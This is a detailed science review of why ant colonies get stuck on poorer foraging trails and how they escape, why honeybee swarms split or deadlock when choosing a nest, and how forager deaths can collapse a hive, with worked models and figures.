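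The two effects are easy to confuse because researchers call both noise. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* argues that noise helps ant colonies adapt, and should help slime moulds and bees too, for general mathematical reasons that have little to do with ants. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* includes random behaviour among the things that can free an animal group from a poor state. Neither point implies that a fixed amount of individual error works equally well at every group size. Occasional errors may be enough for a small group because a few of them can coincide, but a large group needs a steady supply of ants that try something else, or a signal that weakens the old trail.

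## How ant colonies leave a bad trail, 2005 to the present

Since 2005, researchers have described ants that mark dead ends with a repellent, ants that leave crowded food, and ants that turn around on branches they dislike. These findings challenge the view, based on early experiments with bridges and feeders, that colonies are inflexible.

Grüter and colleagues suspected that the feeders partly explained that picture. A laboratory dish of sugar water usually has room for every ant that arrives, but aphids, which supply much of the sugar that ants collect outdoors, produce only a limited amount. In field observations that the team cites, each ant gained less when more nestmates shared a natural food source. An unlimited feeder removes that negative feedback.

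### Crowded feeders

To control crowding, Grüter and colleagues made feeders from sealed dishes with small holes in the base, each large enough for up to eight ants to drink at once. They used six colonies of black garden ants, with 2,400 to 4,700 workers each, and put a feeder at each end of a T-shaped track. Both feeders always held the same 1 molar sugar solution.

When the two feeders had one hole each, the feeder with more ants after five minutes attracted 51% of the ants on average, almost an even split. With three holes each it attracted 59%, and with 27 holes each 63%. The ants therefore broke symmetry only when they had enough room.

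In a second experiment, the better feeder was added 15 minutes after the first and had three times as many holes. When the first feeder had one hole and the second had three, most of the ants were at the second within 10 minutes on average. When the first had nine holes and the second had 27, most stayed at the first.

The first result is partly due to the feeders' capacity. The first feeder's single hole has room for eight ants and the second's three holes have room for 24, so once both feeders were full, 75% of the drinking ants would be at the second, whatever the trails were like. More importantly, the old trail did not stop the second feeder from filling up. Ants that failed to get a drink were about 3.2 times as likely as fed ants to walk towards the other feeder instead of going home.

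Evaporation could hardly explain such a quick change, because this species' trails last at least 40 to 60 minutes. A simulation with 500 ants supported this: the second feeder had more ants than the first about three and a half minutes after it opened, but its branch did not have more pheromone until about eight minutes after. The simulated colony switched even when pheromone never evaporated, although faster evaporation sped up the switch.

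In the simulation, this correction failed in colonies with fewer than 150 foragers because they did not crowd a one-hole feeder enough to switch. It also failed in a colony with 500 foragers when the feeders were about two metres apart, because ants that left hungry rarely found the other feeder.

Crowding also would not help a colony feeding on weak sugar water with room for every ant, as in the original lock-in experiments. The colonies that stayed at the nine-hole feeder may not have been making a mistake, because it had room for 72 ants and the extra holes elsewhere were useful only if more than that wanted to drink at once. Grüter and colleagues expected colonies to switch even faster if the second feeder were also richer, but they varied only access to the sugar.

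The correction wastes trips, since ants have to walk to a full feeder before they look elsewhere. It also spreads out the foragers, which may make food harder to defend against competitors.

### Repellent marks

In *Insect communication*, Robinson, Jackson and colleagues (2005) reported that Pharaoh's ants mark an unrewarding path with a repellent, a "no entry" signal that can turn nestmates back before they reach the end. The researchers gave a colony a forked trail with food on only one branch. They then moved a piece of the empty branch to another colony's forked trail, where both branches had led to food, and placed it at the start of one branch. At the start of the other, they placed a piece with only background marks from exploring ants. Most ants avoided the branch with the piece from the empty branch.

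According to Science News' *Unway Sign*, Robinson became interested in the possibility of a repellent when ants in her trail experiments unexpectedly zigzagged or made U-turns. In the 1990s Nigel Franks and his colleagues had found that adding a hypothetical repellent made a model of ant trails much more efficient, but other scientists had reviewed the idea harshly.

Robinson and colleagues had not identified the chemical, so another explanation was possible. Ants that are not feeding keep exploring, and they may leave a different mixture of attractive marks on an empty branch. Other ants could learn to avoid that mixture even if it contained no repellent.

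*The Bayesian superorganism* describes the repellent as concentrated at forks, where it can stop an attractive trail from becoming too strong. The repellent lasts more than twice as long as the short-lived pheromone that leads to current food. In example runs of one simulation, the food moved to the other branch after 10 minutes. Ants with the repellent found it, with or without an attractive pheromone. Ants with only the attractive pheromone kept going to where the food had been.

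If the attractive pheromone fades in 25 minutes, the repellent could last for nearly an hour and become outdated, so ants might avoid a branch where food has since appeared. More fundamentally, ants may use the repellent only on branches without food, which is where Robinson and colleagues found it. Ants may have no reason to mark a long path or one that leads to a weak sugar solution, since both still lead to food.

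Black garden ants may repel one another without a special signal. In a doctoral thesis, Buckham Bonnett (2013) presented evidence that waxy chemicals that rub off the ants' bodies as they walk can make other foragers choose a different branch. This would automatically make busy paths less attractive. The effect evidently isn't always strong enough, since black garden ants got stuck at the poorer feeder in the original experiments.

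### Old exploration trails and a changed maze

Ants may also abandon a trail more easily if they have already marked other routes. Jeanson and colleagues describe how the big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, lays a long-lasting pheromone while exploring and a short-lived one when recruiting nestmates to food. The short-lived trail fades soon after the food runs out, while the exploration trails still lead to the rest of the territory.

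Researchers in Sydney tested this ant on a bridge with two equal branches. They put food at the end of one branch for 45 minutes, moved it to the other, and later moved it back. In all 15 trials, most ants followed the food both times. The first switch took about 21 minutes on average and the second about 12. In a model of the experiment, ants that find food stop laying exploration pheromone on that branch, so it builds up on the other. In the model, this halved the time the colony needed to switch back, from 22 minutes to 11.

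These colonies stayed focused after exploring. When offered two identical feeders, all 15 colonies favoured one after an hour of exploration, compared with 11 of 15 without it. The drawback is that exploring ants bring home no food.

Argentine ants also seem to benefit. Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011), in *Optimisation in a natural system*, based a maze on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs. Each junction represented an arrangement of three discs, and each path a legal move. The maze was a metre long and had 32,768 routes from nest to food that did not involve turning back. The two shortest ran along its outer edges.

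The main experiment used 60 colonies of 500 or 1,000 workers. Half of the colonies explored the maze for at least two hours before the food arrived. After an hour of foraging, the researchers blocked the short route that the ants were using most. Colonies that had explored first built more efficient trail networks and adapted better to the blockage.

Ants in an open version of the maze preferred the outer edges, so they could have found the shortest routes just by following the edge. Reid and colleagues therefore blocked both of those routes in another version and opened a bridge through the middle. According to Scientific American, about 83% of colonies were using a shortest route after the first hour, and nearly 86% were using the new route an hour after the change. The ants searched around the barrier instead of following their trails back to the nest.

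The second percentage may overstate how well the ants did. Reid and colleagues counted only colonies with a recognisable trail, and they must have left out some of the 24 colonies in this version, because no whole number out of 24 comes to 86%. The missing colonies may have lost their trail and not yet made another.

The maze also differed from the double bridge on which Goss and colleagues found lock-in. A barrier in the maze stopped ants at once, but the long branch of the bridge stayed open and kept leading to food, so the ants there had no such sign to search elsewhere. Reid and colleagues showed that Argentine ants can replace a route that has failed, but did not show that they leave a poor route that still works.

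### Turning back on a slope

Black garden ants did leave a working trail in a later experiment, and crowding played no obvious part. For *Effect of the land area elevation on the collective choice in ants* (2017), Bles, Lozet and colleagues gave this species and the red ant *Myrmica rubra* a forked track with one branch sloping up and the other down. Both branches were open from the start, but for the first 20 minutes only the lower feeder held sugar solution. The researchers then filled the upper feeder with the same solution.

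Among colonies that had settled on the lower feeder, eight of nine black garden ant colonies and five of nine red ant colonies switched, a total of 13 of 18 (72%). In three other trials, the colony had no clear initial preference for the lower feeder. Including those trials, colonies switched in 13 of 21 (62%).

U-turns seem to be the reason. After the upper feeder opened, about 41% of ants of both species turned back on the downward branch, although the trail led down. Only 3% turned back on the upward branch. The ants had shown the same preference in the first minutes, before there was any trail.

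As a rough calculation, suppose 94 of 100 ants follow the old trail onto the lower branch. If 41% of those turn back and take the upper branch, about 45 ants end up there, and their marks soon make it compete strongly with the old trail. If the ants that turn back instead choose again at the fork with the same odds, only about 10 end up on the upper branch. U-turns therefore help most when an ant that rejects one branch then tries the other.

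It is less clear that the upper feeder was better. Ants walked at about the same speed on both branches. Bles and colleagues had expected carrying food downhill to save energy, but they cite a study of leafcutter ants in which walking on any slope, up or down, used more energy than walking on level ground. They suggest the ants may prefer to climb because aphids live on plants above the nest. The colonies may therefore have followed a useful habit to a feeder no better than the first, in which case staying at the lower feeder would not have been a collective failure.

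The experiment shows that black garden ants can leave an established trail when individuals have their own reason to. But each colony had only 100 workers, while a mature one can have more than 5,000. Bles and colleagues expect the preference to be strong enough to make large colonies leave a trail too, but they did not test any.

Ants that turn back lose time when there is nothing better to find. When both branches sloped down, 40% of black garden ants still turned back on the busier one. These colonies did not collect noticeably less food over two hours, so the loss may have been small at this scale.

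### Random variation

Big-headed ants can also move to a better food source while the old one is still available. *Noise-induced Adaptive Decision-Making in Ant-Foraging* (Meyer, Beekman and Dussutour, 2008) reported that existing models could not predict how quickly these ants adapted. Its new model, which added a random term to the equations, matched the behaviour. *Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments* (Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues, 2009) reported that colonies could choose the better of two sources even when conditions changed.

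Ants that lose the trail are only one source of this randomness. Jeanson and colleagues point out that ants also differ in how much pheromone they lay and how much it takes to recruit them. These differences make the strength of a trail fluctuate. For example, if one ant in ten lays ten marks and the rest lay none, the marks of 100 ants fluctuate about as much as those of 10 ants that lay one each. A large enough fluctuation can tip the colony into another state, even though these differences don't lead any ant to new food.

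Both kinds of noise can harm the colony. Lost ants waste trips even when the colony is on its best trail. Although uneven marking does not waste trips directly, the fluctuations it causes can push a colony off a good trail as well as a bad one. Uneven marking therefore helps overall only if the colony leaves bad trails more easily than good ones.

Big-headed ants also use two pheromones, so it is hard to tell how much of their flexibility comes from noise. In 2012 Grüter and colleagues still thought the mechanism in this species needed more study. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* reports theory and experiments on a different task, in which noise and local exploration helped ants through a long series of connected choices rather than a single fork.

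### Speed, focus and flexibility

In the two-trail model, a colony locks in to one trail only if recruitment rises more than proportionally with the number of ants already on it. Grüter and colleagues note that honeybees, whose response is closer to proportional, can send more foragers to a better source that appears late, even without crowding.

The two-trail model shows what ants would gain and lose by responding in the same way. In the earlier example, the old trail could reach a strength of 100 and its rival 150. With an exponent of 2, a colony that started on the old trail kept 94% of its ants there, but one that found the better trail first would leave only 2% on the old one. With an exponent of 1, the response is proportional and there is only one steady state. The colony never gets stuck, but it permanently sends 26% of its ants to the poorer food, whichever trail it started on.

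Switching to the better trail would also be slow. If 2% of the pheromone evaporated each minute, it would take about two and a half hours before half the ants had switched.

Recruitment by direct contact may make lock-in less likely. Rock ants, for example, keep inspecting other nest sites after they have moved, and they can move again if they find a better one. But Jeanson and colleagues point out that losing a single leader early on can change the result, whereas a chemical trail keeps working without the scout that laid it.

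Faster evaporation involves a similar trade-off. In the same model, doubling the evaporation rate has the same effect on the trails as halving the number of foragers. A colony whose old trail could have reached 100 then leaves it for a rival that is 7% stronger, whereas before the rival had to be 67% stronger. But when two trails are equal, the share of ants on the favoured one drops from 96% to 80%. A small colony might lose its trail altogether.

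*Solving the Towers of Hanoi* (2013) extends the idea by comparing ants with slime mould, which the researchers also tested in a maze. They proposed that ants have stronger positive feedback, which should lead them more accurately to the shortest path but keep them more closely to the network they have already built. This was a hypothesis, and the effect of feedback is hard to isolate because the two organisms differ in so many other ways.

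### Where lock-in remains

In most experiments where colonies left an old trail, researchers had made that trail fail or given individual ants a reason to avoid it.

| Ant | Old option after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black garden ant | One-hole feeder, crowded | Most ants moved |
| Black garden ant | Nine-hole feeder, uncrowded | Most ants stayed |
| Black garden ant | Lower feeder on a slope | Eight of nine colonies moved |
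| Black garden ant | Weak sugar, plenty of room | Colony stayed |
| Big-headed ant | Food removed | All colonies moved |
| Argentine ant | Route blocked | Most colonies with a trail found the new route |
| Argentine ant | Long branch still open | Most ants stayed |

The clearest evidence of lock-in still comes from Argentine ants and black garden ants, on trails that keep leading to food, have enough room for the ants at the end, and give no sign along the way of anything better. Big-headed ant colonies, however, moved to better food while the old source was still available. Bles and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which *Tetramorium caespitum* and *Myrmica sabuleti* also moved quickly to a richer source.

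*Combining social and private information* explains that ants need learnt cues to use a trail well, because the pheromone on an unbranched trail doesn't show which way the nest lies. Learnt cues can help ants adapt to new situations, but Czaczkes and colleagues argued that memory alone can keep a colony at a poor food source.

In Manoj and Prasath's 2026 model, colonies still got stuck on a bad trail, but only when the two branches were nearly equal in length and outbound ants marked heavily.

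Lock-in may be less common outdoors than in the laboratory. Grüter and colleagues cite field evidence that ants distribute themselves among groups of aphids according to how much honeydew each group produces rather than which group they found first.

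## Honeybee swarms that split or cannot decide, 1955 to the present

A honeybee swarm has one queen and has to move to one place, whereas an ant colony can divide its foragers among several groups of aphids. When a crowded honeybee colony divides, the old queen and about half the workers leave the hive as a swarm and cluster on a nearby branch, while a daughter queen and the other workers stay behind. The swarm then needs a sheltered cavity, usually in a tree. Colonies in temperate climates survive the winter on 10 kilograms or more of stored honey, which fuels a tight cluster of bees with a surface temperature of about 10 °C (Seeley 1982).

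Normally, several hundred scouts search for cavities, and those that find one advertise it with waggle dances on the surface of the cluster. They dance longer for better sites, but each scout dances less every time she comes back, until she stops. Other scouts follow the dances, inspect the sites and may dance in turn, so the best site usually gains visitors fastest. When about 10 to 20 scouts are at a site at once, they have a quorum. They then return to the cluster and start piping, a high-pitched vibration that prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35 °C. An hour or more later the swarm takes off, and scouts that know the way lead it to its new home.

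### Swarms that took off divided

The German zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered that bees that dance on a swarm are advertising nest sites. Of the 19 swarms in his 1955 study, two took off while their dancers were still divided between two sites. Makinson and Beekman report in *Moving without a purpose* that both swarms split in half in the air and the halves headed in opposite directions.

*Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) describes how both swarms stalled and settled again. The Moosach swarm later agreed on a site and moved there, but the Balcony swarm lost its queen during the split and so failed completely.

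Seeley and Visscher saw a third case themselves on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine. The island has few trees and therefore few natural nest sites. They gave each swarm of about 7,500 bees two identical nest boxes, both 250 metres away but in different directions. Observers counted the scouts at each box every five minutes, while a camera filmed the dances and microphones inside the cluster picked up the piping.

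The researchers watched four swarms. On the third swarm's second day of searching, many scouts gathered at both boxes, and by 11:40 the piping was intense. They usually kept the queen caged, which brought a swarm back to her soon after takeoff. This time they released her to see whether a divided swarm could move.

The swarm took off at 12:04 and formed an unusually large cloud, with some bees on each side of a nearby building. At 12:09 the larger part began to drift towards one box, Broad Cove, but it stopped two minutes later, after about 40 metres. Other bees were already clustering back at the starting point, and by 12:15 about half the swarm had settled there and the queen had landed close by. Only about 10 bees reached the Broad Cove box, and none reached the other one, Devil's Glen. The scouts then resumed dancing, mostly for Broad Cove, and at 13:13 the swarm took off again and moved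 there.

This swarm lost 69 minutes and the energy it spent in the air on the failed takeoff. The episode counts as a collective failure, at least briefly, because the scouts followed their normal rules and either box would have made a good home, but competition between the two kept the swarm from reaching one. The swarm recovered because the bees gathered again near their queen, which the Balcony swarm could not do.

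Lindauer's study is the best guide to how often swarms take off divided. Two of its 19 swarms did, or about 11%, but with so few swarms the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. Seeley and Buhrman (1999), in *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, recorded every dance on three swarms in New York State, and all three had agreed on a site before they left.

The rate of one in four on Appledore Island is less informative, because two identical boxes at the same distance make a close contest likely. In a 2006 article in American Scientist, Seeley, Visscher and the engineer Kevin Passino wrote that swarms with two excellent boxes "routinely" took off while scouts still danced strongly for both. The 2003 observations support this less clearly, because two other swarms left with some disagreement among the dancers but with most of the dancing for one site.

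### Why a quorum allows two decisions

A scout at Broad Cove may see or touch many other scouts there, but she cannot sense how many are at Devil's Glen, 240 metres away. When she returns to the cluster, her piping prompts the other bees to warm up, whichever site she came from. Scouts from two sites can therefore prepare the same swarm for takeoff.

Seeley and Visscher found that piping depended on the number of scouts at a site, not on agreement among the dancers. The day before the third swarm split, its piping started three times, always when at least 15 to 20 scouts were at Devil's Glen. The first two times, the dancing was almost evenly divided between the boxes. Piping stopped once when both boxes had nearly emptied and twice when storm clouds arrived. In the fourth swarm, almost all the dancing was for one box throughout, but piping started only when about 20 scouts were at that box.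 It stopped twice, each time after the number dropped to about 10.

The researchers later delayed the quorum by putting five nest boxes close together, which spread the scouts among them. They report in *American Scientist* that the four swarms took off after an average of 442 minutes with five boxes and 196 minutes with one.

A quorum can rule out a rival only if it requires more than half of the scouts. Scouts spend most of their time at the cluster, so 15 at a box at once means about 150 are visiting it. A swarm with 400 active scouts would have enough for two such quorums. To prevent this, the threshold would have to exceed 200 visiting scouts, or 20 at the box at once. It would also have to rise with the number of scouts in the swarm, which a bee at a nest site has no obvious way of knowing.

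Scouts also stop monitoring the chosen site towards the end, when they return to the cluster before the swarm moves (Seeley, 1979). Early in the preparations, piping stops if the number of scouts at the site falls. Shortly before takeoff that number usually plummets, but the preparations continue.

Waiting for full agreement would avoid most splits, but Seeley and Visscher suggest that the drawbacks would be too great. Scouts would have to move around the cluster sampling one another's dances, which neither they nor Lindauer had seen scouts do. A single scout dancing for a bad site could delay the whole swarm. While they waited, the bees would be exposed to rain and have to live on the 30 to 40 milligrams of sugar solution that each carries.

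The extra wait might often be short, however, because 17 of Lindauer's 19 swarms had agreed by takeoff. A swarm could start warming up when it had a quorum and take off only when the dancers agreed. Real swarms come fairly close to this. Scouts use stop signals to silence other dancers, and Makinson and Beekman explain that these signals become much more frequent once piping has started. The warm-up gives dancers for the losing sites time to stop, but nothing makes the swarm wait if they are still dancing when it ends.

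That margin may have been too short for the swarm that split. Its piping began between 24 and 64 minutes before takeoff, but a recorder fault hid the exact time. In the first swarm, piping began more than two hours before takeoff.

It is hard to tell whether the quorum is worth the risk, because Seeley and Visscher did not estimate how many swarms die from waiting for agreement. If relying on a quorum really causes one swarm in 19 to lose its queen, that is a heavy loss, and waiting would be worse only if the delay killed more swarms than that.

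A simulation described in *American Scientist* supports the idea that the rules are a compromise between speed and accuracy. Larger quorums made decisions slower but more accurate, and a quorum of 15 to 20 bees gave a good balance.

How quickly scouts lost interest in a site also mattered. A scout back from an excellent site might perform 90 circuits of the waggle dance, then about 15 fewer after each further trip, so she would dance on six returns. If she lost only five circuits per trip, she would dance on 18. In the simulation, slower fading made split decisions common, probably because scouts kept recruiting for a second site until it also reached a quorum. When dancing faded faster than in real bees, swarms struggled to reach a quorum at any site.

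### Flight without a destination

In the 20 minutes before takeoff, dancers in the swarm that split made 2,824 waggle runs for the Broad Cove box and 360 for the Devil's Glen box, so 89% were for Broad Cove. But many scouts were still visiting both boxes until shortly before takeoff, and they may have influenced the flight more than the dancing did.

Only the scouts in a flying swarm know the way to the new site. Lindauer saw several hundred "streaker" bees shooting through the top of a swarm and thought they were signalling its direction. Bee Culture's *Flight Guidance Mechanisms Of Honey Bee Swarms* describes a later study that tracked scouts by radar. In the one swarm that reached its destination, both tracked scouts made fast flights towards the new site and slower ones back. The other swarm did not complete the journey, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its scouts disagreed.

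Makinson and Beekman tested whether a swarm can find its way before it has finished choosing a nest site. In a field near Sydney in 2012, they placed four hive boxes around each artificial swarm, each 200 metres from it. They waited until at least 30 scouts had danced and at least two boxes had support. Then they slowly scraped the bees off their board with a pen until the whole swarm was flying.

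None of the eight swarms reached a box. Five settled back on the board, and three drifted 5 to 10 metres and landed on clumps of grass. The researchers scraped two more swarms off the board only after the piping was as loud as it normally is shortly before takeoff. Both flew to a box, as did a swarm that the researchers left alone. If the timing of the scraping made no difference, the chance that the two successes among the ten scraped-off swarms would be these two is 1 in 45.

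Disagreement among the dancers can't fully explain the failures. In the last 15 minutes before the forced takeoff, 11 of the 12 marked dancers on one swarm were advertising the same box, as were 9 of 10 on another, but neither swarm flew there.

Makinson and Beekman suggest that scouts guide the swarm only if they have experienced a quorum at their site. The forced swarms would then have had no guides, while the Appledore swarm would have had two groups of guides with different destinations. This could also explain why one of the two successful swarms flew to a box other than the one its last dancers had advertised. The researchers warn that they may have misread some dances, because bees that can see the sky adjust the angle of their dances.

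Alternatively, the forced swarms may not have been ready to fly, since they had not been through the full warm-up. Makinson and Beekman reject this because the bees flew when scraped off instead of dropping to the ground, and the air was often well above 30 °C. But they recorded a temperature above 30 °C at takeoff for only one of the eight swarms. Six of the eight also needed 10 to 30 minutes of scraping, while both swarms that had been piping loudly needed less than five.

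The best evidence for their explanation is a swarm that took off in less than five minutes at 35 °C but then settled back on the board. Nine of its ten most recent dancers agreed, so neither cold nor disagreement is a likely reason for its failure.

The forced swarms show what a swarm lacks when it leaves too early, but they are not examples of collective failure, because the researchers interrupted the bees' normal behaviour. Most of the forced swarms came back, while the swarms that took off by themselves with two strong groups of dancers split in the air.

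Swarms of the red dwarf honeybee (*Apis florea*) often take off while scouts are still dancing for several places, and they seem to fly in the average direction. Makinson and Beekman point out that this species nests in the open and is fairly flexible about where, so staying together matters more than reaching an exact spot. Flying in the average direction would not help a swarm that needs a cavity. On Appledore Island, for example, a swarm flying midway between the two boxes would have passed about 120 metres from each.

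### Deadlock between equal sites

A swarm can also fail by staying on its branch. Seeley and Buhrman proposed that scouts' gradual loss of interest makes deadlock less likely, since it removes dancers that would otherwise keep dancing for a losing site. In their three swarms, most bees that had danced for a losing site stopped dancing altogether instead of switching to the winner. In *House-hunting by honey bee swarms*, Camazine, Visscher and Finley similarly concluded that agreement depends more on positive feedback and on dancers dropping out than on bees comparing sites.

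A mathematical model suggests that dropping out may not be enough when two sites are equally good. Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, divide the bees into those committed to each site and those that are uncommitted. With two equal sites, the share committed to the first, x₁, changes at the rate

γu − αx₁ + ρux₁ − βx₁x₂

Here x₂ is the share committed to the second site and u is the uncommitted share. The four terms describe what changes a bee's commitment:

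- Discovery (γ): an uncommitted bee finds the site by herself.
- Abandonment (α): a committed bee loses interest.
- Recruitment (ρ): a dancer wins over an uncommitted bee.
- Stop signals (β): supporters of the other site make a committed bee uncommitted again.

The second site follows the same equation with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Subtracting one equation from the other shows how a small lead changes:

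change in lead = (ρu − α) × lead

The lead grows only if recruitment per committed bee (ρu) exceeds abandonment (α). The stop-signal term cancels out because each site loses the same number of bees to it. Stop signals still matter because they increase u, the supply of bees that can be recruited.

Suppose 45 bees support one site and 40 the other, and stop signals make 10 on each side uncommitted, leaving 35 and 30. If dancers then recruit the 20 uncommitted bees in proportion to each side's remaining numbers, the totals become about 46 and 39, and the lead grows from five bees to between six and seven. The larger group has a chance to recruit more of these bees because they become uncommitted before joining a side, whereas army ants that turn round after a head-on meeting join the other side at once.

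Reina and colleagues let the rates depend on a site's quality, v. In their model, bees discover better sites more often, abandon them less readily and signal for them more strongly. Another number, r, sets the strength of dances and stop signals relative to what bees do by themselves. The table's figures come from solving the equations with r at 1 and chosen values of v, so they illustrate the model and are not measurements of bees.

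| Two equal sites | Bees at each site in a tie | Uncommitted | Recruitment (ρu) | Abandonment (α) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (v = 4), no stop signals | 49% | 2% | 0.08 | 0.25 | Tie lasts |
| Good (v = 4), stop signals | 43% | 15% | 0.59 | 0.25 | One site gets 87% |
| Poor (v = 2), stop signals | 41% | 19% | 0.38 | 0.50 | Tie lasts |

Without stop signals, almost every bee is committed to one of the good sites, so the group with a small lead has few bees left to recruit. More generally, the tie can never break in these equations when β is zero. Discovery adds equal numbers of bees to both sites, so the numbers stay steady only if abandonment exceeds recruitment, which makes any lead shrink. To break the tie, stop signals must remove bees from each site faster than discovery adds them.

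This doesn't rule out Seeley and Buhrman's idea. If scouts rarely discover the sites by themselves, the tie is only weakly stable, and chance, which the equations leave out, may be enough to break it in a real swarm.

### Holding out between two poor sites

The poor sites in the table stay tied even though the bees use stop signals. With sites of quality 4, the tie breaks once r exceeds about 0.56, but with sites of quality 2, it breaks only when r exceeds 1.25. At signal strengths between these values, a swarm chooses one of two good sites but stays undecided between two poor ones. In simulations by Reina and colleagues, which include chance, a swarm similarly takes longer to choose between equal sites when both are poor.

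Staying undecided can help because a scout may still find a better site. If a site of quality 4 appears while the model's swarm is tied between two of quality 2, 92% of the bees end up committed to the new site. With r at 10, the tie between the poor sites breaks and 97% of the bees commit to one of them. If the good site appears after that, about 94% of the bees stay committed to the poor one. Strong stop signals can therefore break a deadlock but lock the swarm into a poor site. A real swarm might have flown to the poor site before the good one appeared.

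Waiting is useful only while there is a fair chance of finding a better site. If two mediocre cavities are the best in the area, a swarm that never chooses between them stays exposed to the weather and gains nothing. Reina and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that bees could signal more strongly as time passes, which would let a swarm wait at first and still break the tie later. Scouts do use more stop signals once piping has started, but by then a site has already reached a quorum, so the increase can't help a swarm that is still without one.

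The model also leaves out the split that Lindauer saw. In the simulations that measure how long a swarm takes to choose among several sites, the swarm decides only when 80% of all its bees are committed to one site. Two sites can't both reach that level, so a tied swarm makes no decision. A real quorum is much smaller. If 41% of 400 scouts supported each of two sites, each would have 164 supporters, slightly more than the roughly 150 that visit a site when 15 are there at once. That swarm would be more likely to take off and split than to stay on its branch.

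This also makes it harder for real bees than for simulated ones to wait for a better site, because two poor sites could both reach a quorum. The scouts' standards reduce that risk. After her first visit to a mediocre site, a scout typically performs only about a dozen dance circuits, compared with 100 or more for an excellent one, so the number of visitors to a mediocre site grows slowly.

### Split emigrations in rock ants

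Rock ants also use a quorum to choose a nest, but they can recover from a split after moving. When something damages their nest, a few ants search for a new one and lead nestmates to it one at a time. Once roughly 9 to 17 ants have gathered at a site, they start carrying the remaining nestmates there, which is faster than leading them. As with bees, ants at different sites may reach a quorum at the same time.

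The ants don't all have to leave at the same moment, so they can reach a quorum at two nests and carry nestmates to both without stopping the move. Reina and colleagues report that rock ant colonies often split like this, especially between nests of similar quality, and that the parts later reunite in the best one. They can probably do so because ants that keep inspecting other sites can carry the rest of the colony again.

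A divided bee swarm also has to reunite, but it does so before it has a home, and it can lose its queen in the air. If splitting harms ants less, natural selection may have put less pressure on them to avoid it. Reina and colleagues suggest this may be why an earlier study of rock ants choosing between nests found no sign of Weber's law, which their model predicts for bees.

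## Honeybee colonies that collapse when foragers die early, 2007 to the present

A honeybee colony has to replace its workers continually, because in summer they live for only a few weeks. From 2006, American beekeepers reported hives in which this replacement had suddenly failed. The hives still contained stored food and dead brood (immature bees), but few or no adult bees. Researchers called the pattern colony collapse disorder.

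Colony collapse disorder alarmed the industry enough that state inspectors began contributing to a national survey of colony losses in 2007, according to the Apiary Inspectors of America's *US Beekeeping Survey*. *Modeling Honey Bee Populations* puts average losses after 2006 at about 30%, compared with 10–15% historically, and attributes only part of them to the disorder.

Khoury, Myerscough and Barron write in *A Quantitative Model of Honey Bee Colony Population Dynamics* (2011) that the amount of abandoned brood suggests most adults disappear within a few weeks. Tests on affected colonies had found many parasites and viruses but no single cause, and most researchers suspected an accumulation of stresses. Khoury and colleagues asked whether a colony's response to losing foragers could explain why it failed so fast.

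### How foragers keep younger bees at home

A worker takes three weeks to develop from egg to adult. She then works inside the hive, where few bees die, and normally begins to forage when she is two or three weeks old, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Stressed bees die sooner, leading to abrupt collapse of colonies* (2015). Foraging is far more dangerous, and foragers in healthy colonies survive about 6.5 days on average.

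When foragers pass food to hive bees, they also pass on ethyl oleate, a chemical that delays the start of foraging. If many foragers die, young bees receive less of it and start foraging earlier. If there are too many foragers and too few nurses, some foragers return to nursing. Colonies that researchers set up with no foragers, or with only foragers, soon moved back towards the usual proportions.

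This is negative feedback, and it protects a colony that loses its foragers in a storm from running out of food. Khoury and colleagues proposed that it does harm when foragers keep dying:

1. A disease, poison or other stress shortens foragers' lives.
2. With fewer foragers to hold them back, younger bees start foraging.
3. These bees are weaker foragers and die sooner, so still younger bees replace them.
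4. Fewer bees remain to care for the brood, so fewer new workers emerge.

The response therefore restores the proportion of foragers but shrinks the colony. Other researchers had suggested a similar effect for the gut parasite *Nosema ceranae*, and Khoury and colleagues extended the idea to anything that keeps forager deaths high.

### The equations and the threshold

Their model divides adult workers into hive bees (H) and foragers (F). The numbers change each day at these rates:

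dH/dt = L(H + F)/(w + H + F) − H(α − σF/(H + F))

dF/dt = H(α − σF/(H + F)) − mF

The first term is the number of new adults each day. The queen lays L eggs a day, but a small colony can rear only some of them. With L at 2,000 and w at 27,000, a colony of 27,000 bees rears half the eggs, or 1,000 a day.

Both equations include a term that gives the rate at which hive bees become foragers. With α at 0.25, hive bees would start foraging after an average of four days if the colony had no foragers. With σ at 0.75, recruitment slows as the proportion of foragers rises and stops when a third of the bees forage. Above that proportion, foragers return to hive work. Foragers die at a daily rate m, and the model assumes that hive bees do not die.

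Breda, Frizzera and colleagues (2022), in *A deeper understanding of system interactions can explain contradictory field results*, give formulas for the model's steady state. The colony stops changing when new adults balance dead foragers. Writing N for the total number of bees, this means

L/(w + N) = m × (share of bees that forage)

When m is 0.10, the formulas give a forager share of 28.1%, so 2.81% of the colony dies each day. Dividing 2,000 by 0.0281 gives about 71,100, and subtracting 27,000 leaves a colony of about 44,100 bees. When m is 0.24, the forager share is 23.5%, and the same calculation gives a colony of about 8,500 bees.

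The table gives more results from these equations, using the chosen values. These results are not measurements of real colonies.

| Daily forager death rate | Average foraging life | Average time in hive first | Share that forage | Steady colony size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 days | 26 days | 28% | 44,100 |
| 0.154 | 6.5 days | 18 days | 26% | 22,800 |
| 0.24 | 4.2 days | 14 days | 24% | 8,500 |
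| 0.30 | 3.3 days | 12 days | 22% | 3,300 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 days | – | – | 0 |

The threshold is a forager death rate of about 0.355 per day, which corresponds to an average of 2.8 days of foraging. Even a tiny colony can grow by at most 7.4% a day (2,000/27,000) before deaths are counted. At the threshold, forager deaths remove 7.4% of the colony each day, and at any higher death rate the colony shrinks to nothing.

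Much of the damage comes from the colony's response, as workers start foraging at a younger age. When the forager death rate, m, rises from 0.10 to 0.24, an average worker's adult life shortens by about 18 days. Only six of those are days of foraging, and the other 12 are days she would otherwise have spent in the hive.

If hive bees instead always waited 26 days to start foraging, however few foragers were left, the equations would give a stable colony of about 29,100 bees with m at 0.40. Breda and colleagues prove more generally that a colony survives at any forager death rate if α is no greater than L/w, which means that hive bees wait at least 13.5 days on average even in a colony without foragers.

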